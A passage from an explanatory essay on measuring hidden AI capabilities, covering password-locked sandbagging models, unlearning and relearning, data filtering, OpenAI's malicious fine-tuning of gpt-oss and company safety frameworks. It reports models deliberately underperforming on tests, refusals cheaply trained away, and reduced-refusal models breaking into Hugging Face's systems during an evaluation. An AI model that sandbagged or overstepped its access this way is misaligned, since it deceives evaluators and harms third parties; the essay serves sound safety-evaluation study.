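These locks may have been easy to remove because the researchers added them late, to finished models. To check, they trained some tiny models with the lock in place from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still a small amount. Hidden skills in real models may still be harder to restore. The researchers had just trained their models to do the hidden task well, which probably made the skill easier to recover than one a model learned incidentally.

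### Later attempts

Password locking is now a common way to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it one of two established protocols and describes retraining on correct demonstrations as the most widely used way to recover the hidden skill.

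The result has held up on larger models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested their method on eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The method changes a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. It closed 94% to 101% of the gap between the sandbagged score and the honest one, about as much as retraining did. If a model scored 30% when locked and 80% when honest, closing 94% of the gap would bring it to 77%.

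Le and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hofstätter and others in which retraining recovered a hidden skill but steering the model's internal activity, a simpler method, did not. They attribute steering's failure to the lock behaving like a switch. Accuracy stays low until the internal signal gets close to the value it has when the model answers honestly, so a small push has no effect.

A correction worked out on grade-school science questions also recovered withheld answers about hazardous subjects. The correction depended on how the skill had been hidden, not on which skill it was. Prompting, retraining and reward-based training each left a different internal trace, so a tester who doesn't know how a skill was hidden may look for the wrong trace.

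### Training a model to forget

A locked model is designed to keep its skill. Developers use unlearning to remove a skill, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it.

In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered the language model Yi-6B's score on the targeted material from 78.9% to zero. Special prompts and jailbreaks did not bring the knowledge back, but retraining raised the score to 78.2%. Harding and Sharadin's definition, which depends on whether some prompt works, gives little reason to credit the unlearned model with this knowledge, but the retraining result suggests that the knowledge was still there.

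But the retraining might have taught the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024) ruled this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by testing on different facts from the ones they retrained on. One of their datasets paired twentieth-century events with their years. They made a model unlearn all the pairs, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so any of the 157 that the model recovered must have been in the weights already.

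Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from the model's main training, whichever unlearning method was used. That figure is the retrained model's score divided by the original score, so it includes some credit for guessing. If the original model got 60% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery would be a score of 53%, but blind guessing would score 25%, which counts as a 42% recovery. Even allowing for this, most of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

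Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not 1948. If unlearning had fully removed the date, the final weights would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In the notation of information theory, with Y for the answer and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the two share no information:

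> I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Newer unlearning methods have had mixed results. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), two unlearned versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions after modest retraining. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its new method also becomes less effective when someone retrains the model on the forgotten text.

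*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives the best evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge. The researchers retrained a model on two of the five topics it had been trained to forget, then asked it 60 questions about the other three. It got three right after 200 steps of retraining and nine right after 1,000. The test was similar to Deeb and Roger's, but most of the knowledge did not return. That knowledge may be gone, or a different kind of retraining might still recover it.

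### Leaving the material out

Developers can also avoid teaching a model the dangerous material. In the largest test of this among the studies here, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words related to biological threats. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and did not visibly harm the model's other abilities.

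The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by retraining them on scientific text about such threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the models remained resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after training, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject.

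The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test, in which each question came with a paper summary that contained the answer. Filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read about it. Greenblatt and colleagues would not count this as possessing the knowledge, because they exclude prompts that supply the capability being tested, such as a dictionary in a translation test. But a model connected to a search engine can find the information itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that when information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail the open-book test too, but no model resisted retraining combined with the open-book summaries.

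Smaller experiments suggest that more precise filters work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered out single tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, though all these models are tiny by current standards.

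Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to make toxic. They suspect that a model doesn't need precise facts to be rude, but can't work out a detailed laboratory result it has never read.

### Comparing two costs

A model trained to hide a skill can give the same answers as one never taught it, but relearn the skill faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They took one model that had learned English and Korean and another that had learned only English, and trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they then retrained both on Korean, the model that had once known Korean learned it much faster. A third model,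 which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

This suggests a criterion: a skill is present if it returns with far less data and computation than learning it afresh would take. OpenAI's Codex paper used a similar idea when it allowed retraining on far less data than the original training. The comparison can be written as a ratio:

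> relearning ratio = cost of restoring the skill / cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it

A ratio near zero means the skill was mostly still there. If the ratio is near one, the model's past training gives it no advantage.

Suppose a developer has a suspect model that scores no better than chance on four-option questions about a laboratory technique. She also has a control model of the same size, trained on the same text minus everything about that technique. She retrains both in the same way until they answer new questions well. For simplicity, assume that each model improves all at once.

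| Cost | Suspect model | Control model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5 | 1,000 | 1/200 |
| Computing time | 3 minutes | 10 hours | 1/200 |

The suspect model and the control model did equally badly on the first test, but the suspect clearly had something the control lacked. If the suspect had needed 900 examples, the ratio would have been 0.9, and the developer could reasonably have said the skill was absent.

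In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep biology out of a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model up to the level of one trained normally. The ratios below use the strictest filter as the control.

| Method | Biology text needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, by a common method called RMU | 13 million tokens | 0.14 |
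| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens | 0.92 |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million tokens | 1 |
| Confining biology to one part of the model and deleting that part | 92 million tokens | 1 |

By this measure, unlearning left most of the biology in place, since the model needed only a seventh of the text. Deleting a part of the model worked as well as never teaching it biology, even though the model had read the biology articles during training. But this was a single experiment on a very small model.

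### Can't any model be taught anything?

With enough data, a model can learn almost any skill, so successful retraining alone doesn't show that the skill was already there. The ratio addresses this by comparing the training needed with what it takes to teach the skill from scratch. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could presumably learn the missing biology from enough text, but if a model needs as much training as one that was never taught the skill, that is a sign that the skill was absent. Similarly, a lapsed pianist may need a weekend of practice and a beginner three years, and the beginner's eventual success doesn't show that she could play before she practiced.

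The reply depends on having a fair control, and Deeb and Roger name the lack of a reliable baseline as the main weakness of measuring relearning time. Compared with a network that has learned nothing, not even English, any trained model would learn virology quickly and seem to have known it already. The control should match the model being tested in everything except the skill, but building one means training a second model from scratch, which is very expensive for a leading model. A cheap alternative, which Deeb and Roger used, is to retrain the model on some facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. A model that never knew the tested facts could not learn them this way, however long it trained, so any real recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge. This works for dates but not for a general skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

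Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure that may partly do without a control. It counts the bits of useful information that a model absorbs in training. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its surprise at the right answer, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. Then:

> bits absorbed = sum over all examples of (surprise at that example − the final model's average surprise at new ones)

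A model that guesses among four options has a surprise of 2 bits. Suppose this falls by 1.8 bits, to 0.2, once the model has the skill. In the invented example, the suspect absorbs 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits, and the control absorbs 1,000 × 1.8 = 1,800 bits.

The way bits absorbed per example change as the developer adds examples is also informative. The suspect absorbs 0.9 bits per example when trained on ten examples, and this average only falls with more, because the model has nothing left to learn. The control absorbs nothing from its first 500 examples, since it is still guessing, but averages 0.9 bits per example over 2,000. An initial rise therefore suggests that training taught the skill, while a fall from the start suggests that the model already had it. However, a model that is only learning how to format its answers can also show an early fall, and the result depends on the training method.

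Donoway and colleagues preview experiments that use a related measure, the amount of information a model can absorb per trainable weight before a low-compute form of retraining begins to fall behind. The two kinds of training differed on this measure by a factor of about 100. First teaching the model the same skill in another notation cut the measure by a factor of 10 to 100. So there are intermediate cases, where a model lacks a skill but has most of what it needs to learn it. Shilov and colleagues' result, a ratio of one seventh, may be one of these. No ratio marks the boundary between having a skill and lacking it, so a tester who wants a yes or no has to choose a cutoff.

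A high ratio is also weaker evidence than a low one. Some defenses slow recovery by making a model harder to retrain, without removing any knowledge. Damage to the whole model, as in some of the *TRIAGE* tests, has the same effect. If the control was fair, a quick recovery is hard to explain unless the model kept some of its knowledge.

For someone planning misuse, the total time and money needed matter more than the ratio. The control in the invented example never had the skill, but anyone with its weights could add it in ten hours. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which O'Brien and colleagues admit is "not a very large amount". They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, because the harmless stand-in datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. A group with that much money and some expert help might teach a model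 a skill even if any reasonable cutoff for the ratio would count the model as lacking it.

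## gpt-oss: measuring what holders of the weights could obtain

Retraining a model as O'Brien and colleagues did requires a copy of its weights, which anyone can get if the developer publishes them. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive license. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that others could do with it.

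### What a download leaves behind

A company's filters and account rules don't apply to copies of a model that other people run on their own computers. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable.

People who download a model's weights also get its trained refusals, but they can cheaply train them away. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report on open models, cites an experiment that did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without hurting its performance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a similar cost for the 70-billion-weight version. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models have already had their safeguards trained away, so many people don't need to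 do it themselves. Others weaken the safeguards by accident while retraining a model for a harmless purpose, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

A refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what someone who holds the weights can get from a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both models resist known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, one of its closed models. That result is useful to a business building a customer service bot on gpt-oss, but not to anyone worried about what people could do by retraining the models.

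### The attacker OpenAI imagined

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's tests. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for retraining, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

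The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text.

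They compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks. They did not retrain the other open models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them.

### Results in biology and cybersecurity

These are the results on OpenAI's four main biology tests:

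| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against the open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | About level with all three |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above |

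The retrained model beat o3 only on the multiple-choice test, by one point. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, tested it separately and found it somewhat better than DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues say its average score on SecureBio's automated tests was similar to o3's, while the model card says it was below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both may be right, because SecureBio also set longer tasks and had people probe the model by hand.

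Retraining did little to improve the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed about three points below o3's. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The browser didn't help much either, since the model left it unused 74% of the time.

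Each of these challenge scores counted a problem as solved if any of 12 tries succeeded. To estimate what more tries would achieve, the researchers fitted a curve that allows for tries being related:

> chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single try, and α measures how independent the tries are. If p is 5% and α is 1, the tries are independent, and the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 99%. If α is 0.5, the 100 tries count as only 10 independent ones, and the chance is 40%. From their data, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

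### The decision to release

OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion, because OpenAI had already judged o3 below High.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already get from other open models. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was freely available, and wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

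SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training data on finding errors in procedures. It declined to apply a more elaborate testing setup to every evaluation because it expected little further gain.

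METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check how the retrained model compared with o3, but not how close either came to OpenAI's thresholds.

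METR's review was also limited. OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Ability that was hidden and ability that was added

The released gpt-oss scored about zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the experts. Some of that gain came from knowledge the model already had, and some may have come from the browser and the extra training.

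Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released model scores 0% on such a test, 30% after training removes its refusals, and 40% after it also gets a browser and specialist training. Then:

> total gain (40 points) = hidden by refusals (30) + added by tools and further training (10)

OpenAI did not have to separate old ability from new, because an attacker with the weights could obtain both. A browser also belongs in the count if the attacker can connect one, even though it supplies facts that were never in the weights. Someone measuring only the abilities the model already had would count the 30 points, and perhaps part of the last 10 if the relearning ratio showed that some of that ability was old.

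Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never refused the test tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability that the retraining could reveal.

Reporting the stages separately, as OpenAI did in several of its charts, is still useful because they apply to different attackers. Removing refusals is cheap, so in the invented example 30% is a fair estimate for someone with the weights and a few hundred dollars. The 40% applies to someone with specialist data and a much larger budget.

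The study limits the attacker's resources, so it doesn't count everything that anyone could ever teach the model as one of the model's capabilities. But an attacker with a budget in the millions might be able to afford the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. The assumption that the attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch therefore rests largely on the expertise required and the cost of all the experiments that come before a final training run.

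### Few attackers have a laboratory's skill

One could argue that the study measured a threat that barely exists. Hardly any criminals have OpenAI's training methods. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users of open models won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and NTIA points out that hackers may not think it worth the effort to update techniques that already work.

For gpt-oss, this objection strengthens the conclusion. If a team with OpenAI's skills could not get the model to High, a less skilled attacker using the same methods would be unlikely to. The objection would have mattered if the model had reached High, because a High score obtained with millions of dollars would not show that an amateur could get the same.

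But an amateur may not have to do the work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a large and growing number of people and companies that modify other developers' models. These downstream developers can increase the risk unintentionally, for instance by improving a skill that has both good and bad uses. If one of them publishes the improved weights, anyone can use them without paying for the training. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and releases the result. OpenAI's threat model left this case out, although it may be the most likely way for an unskilled attacker to get a much stronger version of gpt-oss.

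### Elicitors who don't exist yet

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month and which nobody could withdraw.

This changes which elicitor the developer should consider. Let p(t) be the best success rate that anyone can get from the weights using the methods known at time t. New methods add to the old ones, so p(t) can rise but not fall. The developer of a closed model can test it again next year and withdraw it if p(t) has grown too large. The developer of an open model has to decide whether to release it when it can only estimate p(0), and attackers will be able to use any methods discovered later.

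Even p(0) was probably higher than OpenAI's result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools were simple. They also did not try putting back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. Doing so might not have helped much, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini even though OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology sources for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. Casper and colleagues add that most research on tampering has looked at retraining, but attackers can also merge models or edit their weights directly.

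A developer can allow for better methods by leaving a margin. If the retrained model scores s, the danger threshold is T, and later methods might raise the score by as much as g points, the developer would release the weights only if s + g is below T. In cybersecurity, none of the additional methods OpenAI tried added more than four points, which suggests that g was small for the techniques of 2025 but is much weaker evidence about those of 2030. Because OpenAI has not published its thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell how much margin there was. METR's complaint about unclear criteria is therefore more serious for an open release than for a closed one.

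A different reply is that other open models are improving too. Zhang notes that by December 2025 the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. An attacker in 2026 would probably start with a newer model, so better ways to retrain gpt-oss may add little to the danger.

This seems right about gpt-oss, but it would be a bad rule for every developer to follow. If each of ten releases is only two points better than the best open model before it, every developer can truthfully say that its contribution was small, but the attacker still ends up with a model 20 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

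### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can do everything that someone with an open model can do, provided the thief has computers to run it on. The main difference is the probability of getting access:

> chance of success = chance of getting the weights × chance of success with them

Suppose an attacker with the weights would succeed 40% of the time. For an open model, the chance of getting the weights is 100%, so the overall chance of success is 40%. If the attacker has a 5% chance of stealing a closed model's weights, the overall chance is 2%. The 40% and 5% are invented, and the real probability of theft is hard to estimate. The calculation also covers only one attacker, while an open release gives the weights to everyone at once.

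The objection about skill is weaker here, because a group that can break into a leading AI company can probably also retrain a model. The closed model may also be more capable than any model the thief could download. If the thief posts the weights online, everyone else can almost certainly get them too, and the developer can't recall them.

Some companies also let customers retrain a closed model through an API without giving them the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that removed a closed model's refusals this way. But the company can still inspect the training data and shut off access, which it couldn't do if the weights were stolen.

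### Testing of open models in 2026

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported tests of malicious retraining before release. Other developers may have run such tests privately, and the paper takes its main examples from 2025, so it doesn't establish whether each 2026 release was tested. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, called this kind of testing "currently uncommon in practice".

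*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that testing a model with retraining attacks should be a necessary step before any open release, and that developers should consider the whole range of altered versions that might follow, not only the one they publish. There is no agreed way to do this yet. Casper and colleagues point out that retraining attacks can vary in data, length and many other settings, and testing every combination would cost too much. They also worry that developers who test only the published version can improve their results by adding superficial safeguards that a weight holder could remove in minutes.

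## Company safety frameworks: scores before and after safeguards

A developer that tests a model only in the form customers will get can lower the model's danger score by training it to refuse. OpenAI avoided this problem in its first safety framework by rating each model twice, without safeguards and with them. It dropped the rating with safeguards in 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, therefore has a single rating for hacking, the highest on OpenAI's scale, although the public version refuses much of the work that the rating is based on.

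### Two ratings for each model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting on their own. In each area, OpenAI would run the same tests on two versions of a model and rate each version Low, Medium, High or Critical. The "pre-mitigation" rating was for the most dangerous version OpenAI knew how to make, which could be one retrained for a particular misuse with no safeguards. The "post-mitigation" rating was for the model with its safeguards on, and testers were again supposed to use the best elicitation methods they knew.

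The rating without safeguards determined how closely OpenAI had to guard the weights. The rating with safeguards determined whether it could release the model or keep developing it:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Extra security against theft? | Release allowed? | Further development allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Low | No | Yes | Yes |
| High | Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
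| Critical | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Critical | Critical | Yes | No | Only to make it safer |

For a model rated Critical without safeguards, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it wouldn't start Critical-level tasks unless someone told it to.

OpenAI handled refused behaviors sensibly. It counted them when deciding how to secure the model against theft, but when deciding whether to release the model, it discounted them to the extent that the safeguards worked.

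The effect of safeguards on the rating was hard to measure, though. One safeguard on OpenAI's list was to offer a model only to trusted users, which doesn't change the model's answers, so rerunning the tests would give the same score. Another was to remove material from the training data, which leaves no version without the safeguard to test unless the company trains a second model. For refusals, the rating with safeguards depended on how good the testers were at jailbreaking, and an outsider might later find a better jailbreak.

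### One rating and a report on safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" in its change log. The change log doesn't explain why, but the problems above probably contributed. OpenAI used to describe both of its ratings as levels of risk. It now rates a model's capability once, as High, Critical or neither, and separately judges how much risk remains after safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Capabilities Report replaced the old scorecard and a Safeguards Report covers the protections. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and advises the company's leaders on release.

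To rate a model's capabilities, testers try to elicit everything that the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could. They use the model's strongest settings, the best available tools and a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also retrain the model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Refused behaviors therefore count fully toward the capability rating.

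In the Safeguards Report, OpenAI can argue that users can't get past the refusals, that monitors will catch misusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The evidence it suggests is mostly about how hard attacks are and how fast the company responds, such as how much effort testers need for a successful jailbreak, how long the company takes to fix one, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection. These measures suit bans and vetting, which OpenAI could not assess by rerunning the capability tests.

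OpenAI doesn't completely separate capability from safeguards. It lists unlearning and training-data filtering among its safeguards, but if filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, as it seems to have done in *Deep Ignorance*, the model has no hidden ability to guard against, and its capability rating should fall.

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is based on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose a novice would succeed at a task 5% of the time with 2021 tools, 25% with other companies' current models and 30% with a new OpenAI model. The gain is 25 points against the 2021 baseline but only five against the current one. Unlike a score on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, OpenAI's capability rating therefore doesn't fall as other models improve. However, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases an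 equally dangerous system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and still protects its own model better.

### How GPT-6 Astra can be Critical and still refuse

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

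OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence that led the company to rate Astra Critical on September 1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test's flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

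OpenAI notes beside its benchmark results that they reflect access through Daybreak Blue, its program for defenders, and "not the default production configuration". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version was limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked the creation of exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

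OpenAI wrote in its summary of the rating that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore describes what Astra can do for OpenAI's testers, vetted users with enough access, and anyone who steals the weights. This is consistent with the refusals, which show how Astra responds to a typical user.

It is harder to say which score applies to an outsider who keeps trying. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that customers face. An outsider would therefore probably find the product harder to break than the model. But an outsider can also adapt and try again. OpenAI ran other tests in which the attacker adjusts its approach over several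 turns, and it counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed.

OpenAI never gave the public version its own level. The 2023 rules would have required it to bring Astra from Critical down to Medium before release. In 2026 it instead concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". An outsider can't tell whether this standard is stricter or looser. Other companies' policies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies and found that none set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

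The Critical rating also affected work inside OpenAI, where refusals to customers offer little protection. The company's researchers run versions of its models that refuse less. In July, during a hacking evaluation, versions that OpenAI said had "reduced cyber refusals" broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI afterward paused some of its training for two weeks. It also encrypted saved copies of Astra and began monitoring all internal use of the model with tools.

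In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not announce plans to revise it until August 18, eleven days after its first warning about Astra. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, described changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but proposed nothing new about how to count refused behavior. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 definition of Critical.

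### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also distinguished what a model can do from what its released product will do for users. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it told testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, and therefore to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities.

Anthropic had a different standard for the product. Stelling and colleagues quote the requirement for ASL-3, its third safety level, that people with "realistic access levels and resources" be highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. This is close to the elicitor-relative account of capability because it includes access, a budget and a success rate, but it doesn't quantify any of them.

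Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but still tests models that don't refuse, such as the helpful-only version it used for most of Mythos 5's weapons tests. In the system card, it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic counted the refused behaviors in reaching this conclusion. The conclusion is about the weights, so it would also apply to Fable 5, whatever its classifiers block.

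Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and recommends how well a model should be secured against theft at each one. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company justifies one of these recommendations by saying that an attacker with "unrestricted access" to the model might use it to develop more powerful models. That reasoning only makes sense if the level includes whatever the weights can do without safeguards.

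Amazon and Microsoft still commit to the older method of rerunning tests on models with safeguards in place to see whether the safeguards are adequate.

### Should companies publish both scores?

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish test results from before and after safeguards are added. It reviewed what companies had reported for models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that only OpenAI had given both, for o1. Anthropic had reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but not for the safeguarded models. Google had reported results only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

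To show why both results matter, the researchers tested four models. They first asked questions about chemistry that were related to weapons but harmless enough to get past the safeguards. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and recorded how often each model complied:

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
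|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 scored about the same as GPT-4o on knowledge but complied far less often. Its compliance score was close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, though someone who stole both models' weights would learn more from o1. Either score alone would miss one of these differences. The researchers concluded that o1 seemed safe to offer through an API as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure, while GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards.

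The test is only a demonstration. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so the first column measures the knowledge in the public models' answers to fairly harmless questions. The compliance rate doesn't show whether the dangerous answers were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the cutoffs behind their conclusions, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary.

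The argument for publishing both scores is still a good one, and it is compatible with OpenAI's complaint about rerunning tests. FAR.AI wants companies to test the safeguarded model under attack, and OpenAI says it wants this too. They disagree about whether results from before and after safeguards should use the same scale. For Astra, OpenAI reported exploits before safeguards and refusal rates after, and nobody can combine the two to estimate what an outsider could get from the model. A refusal rate also leaves out the jailbreak tax, which is the drop in a model's performance when it is jailbroken.

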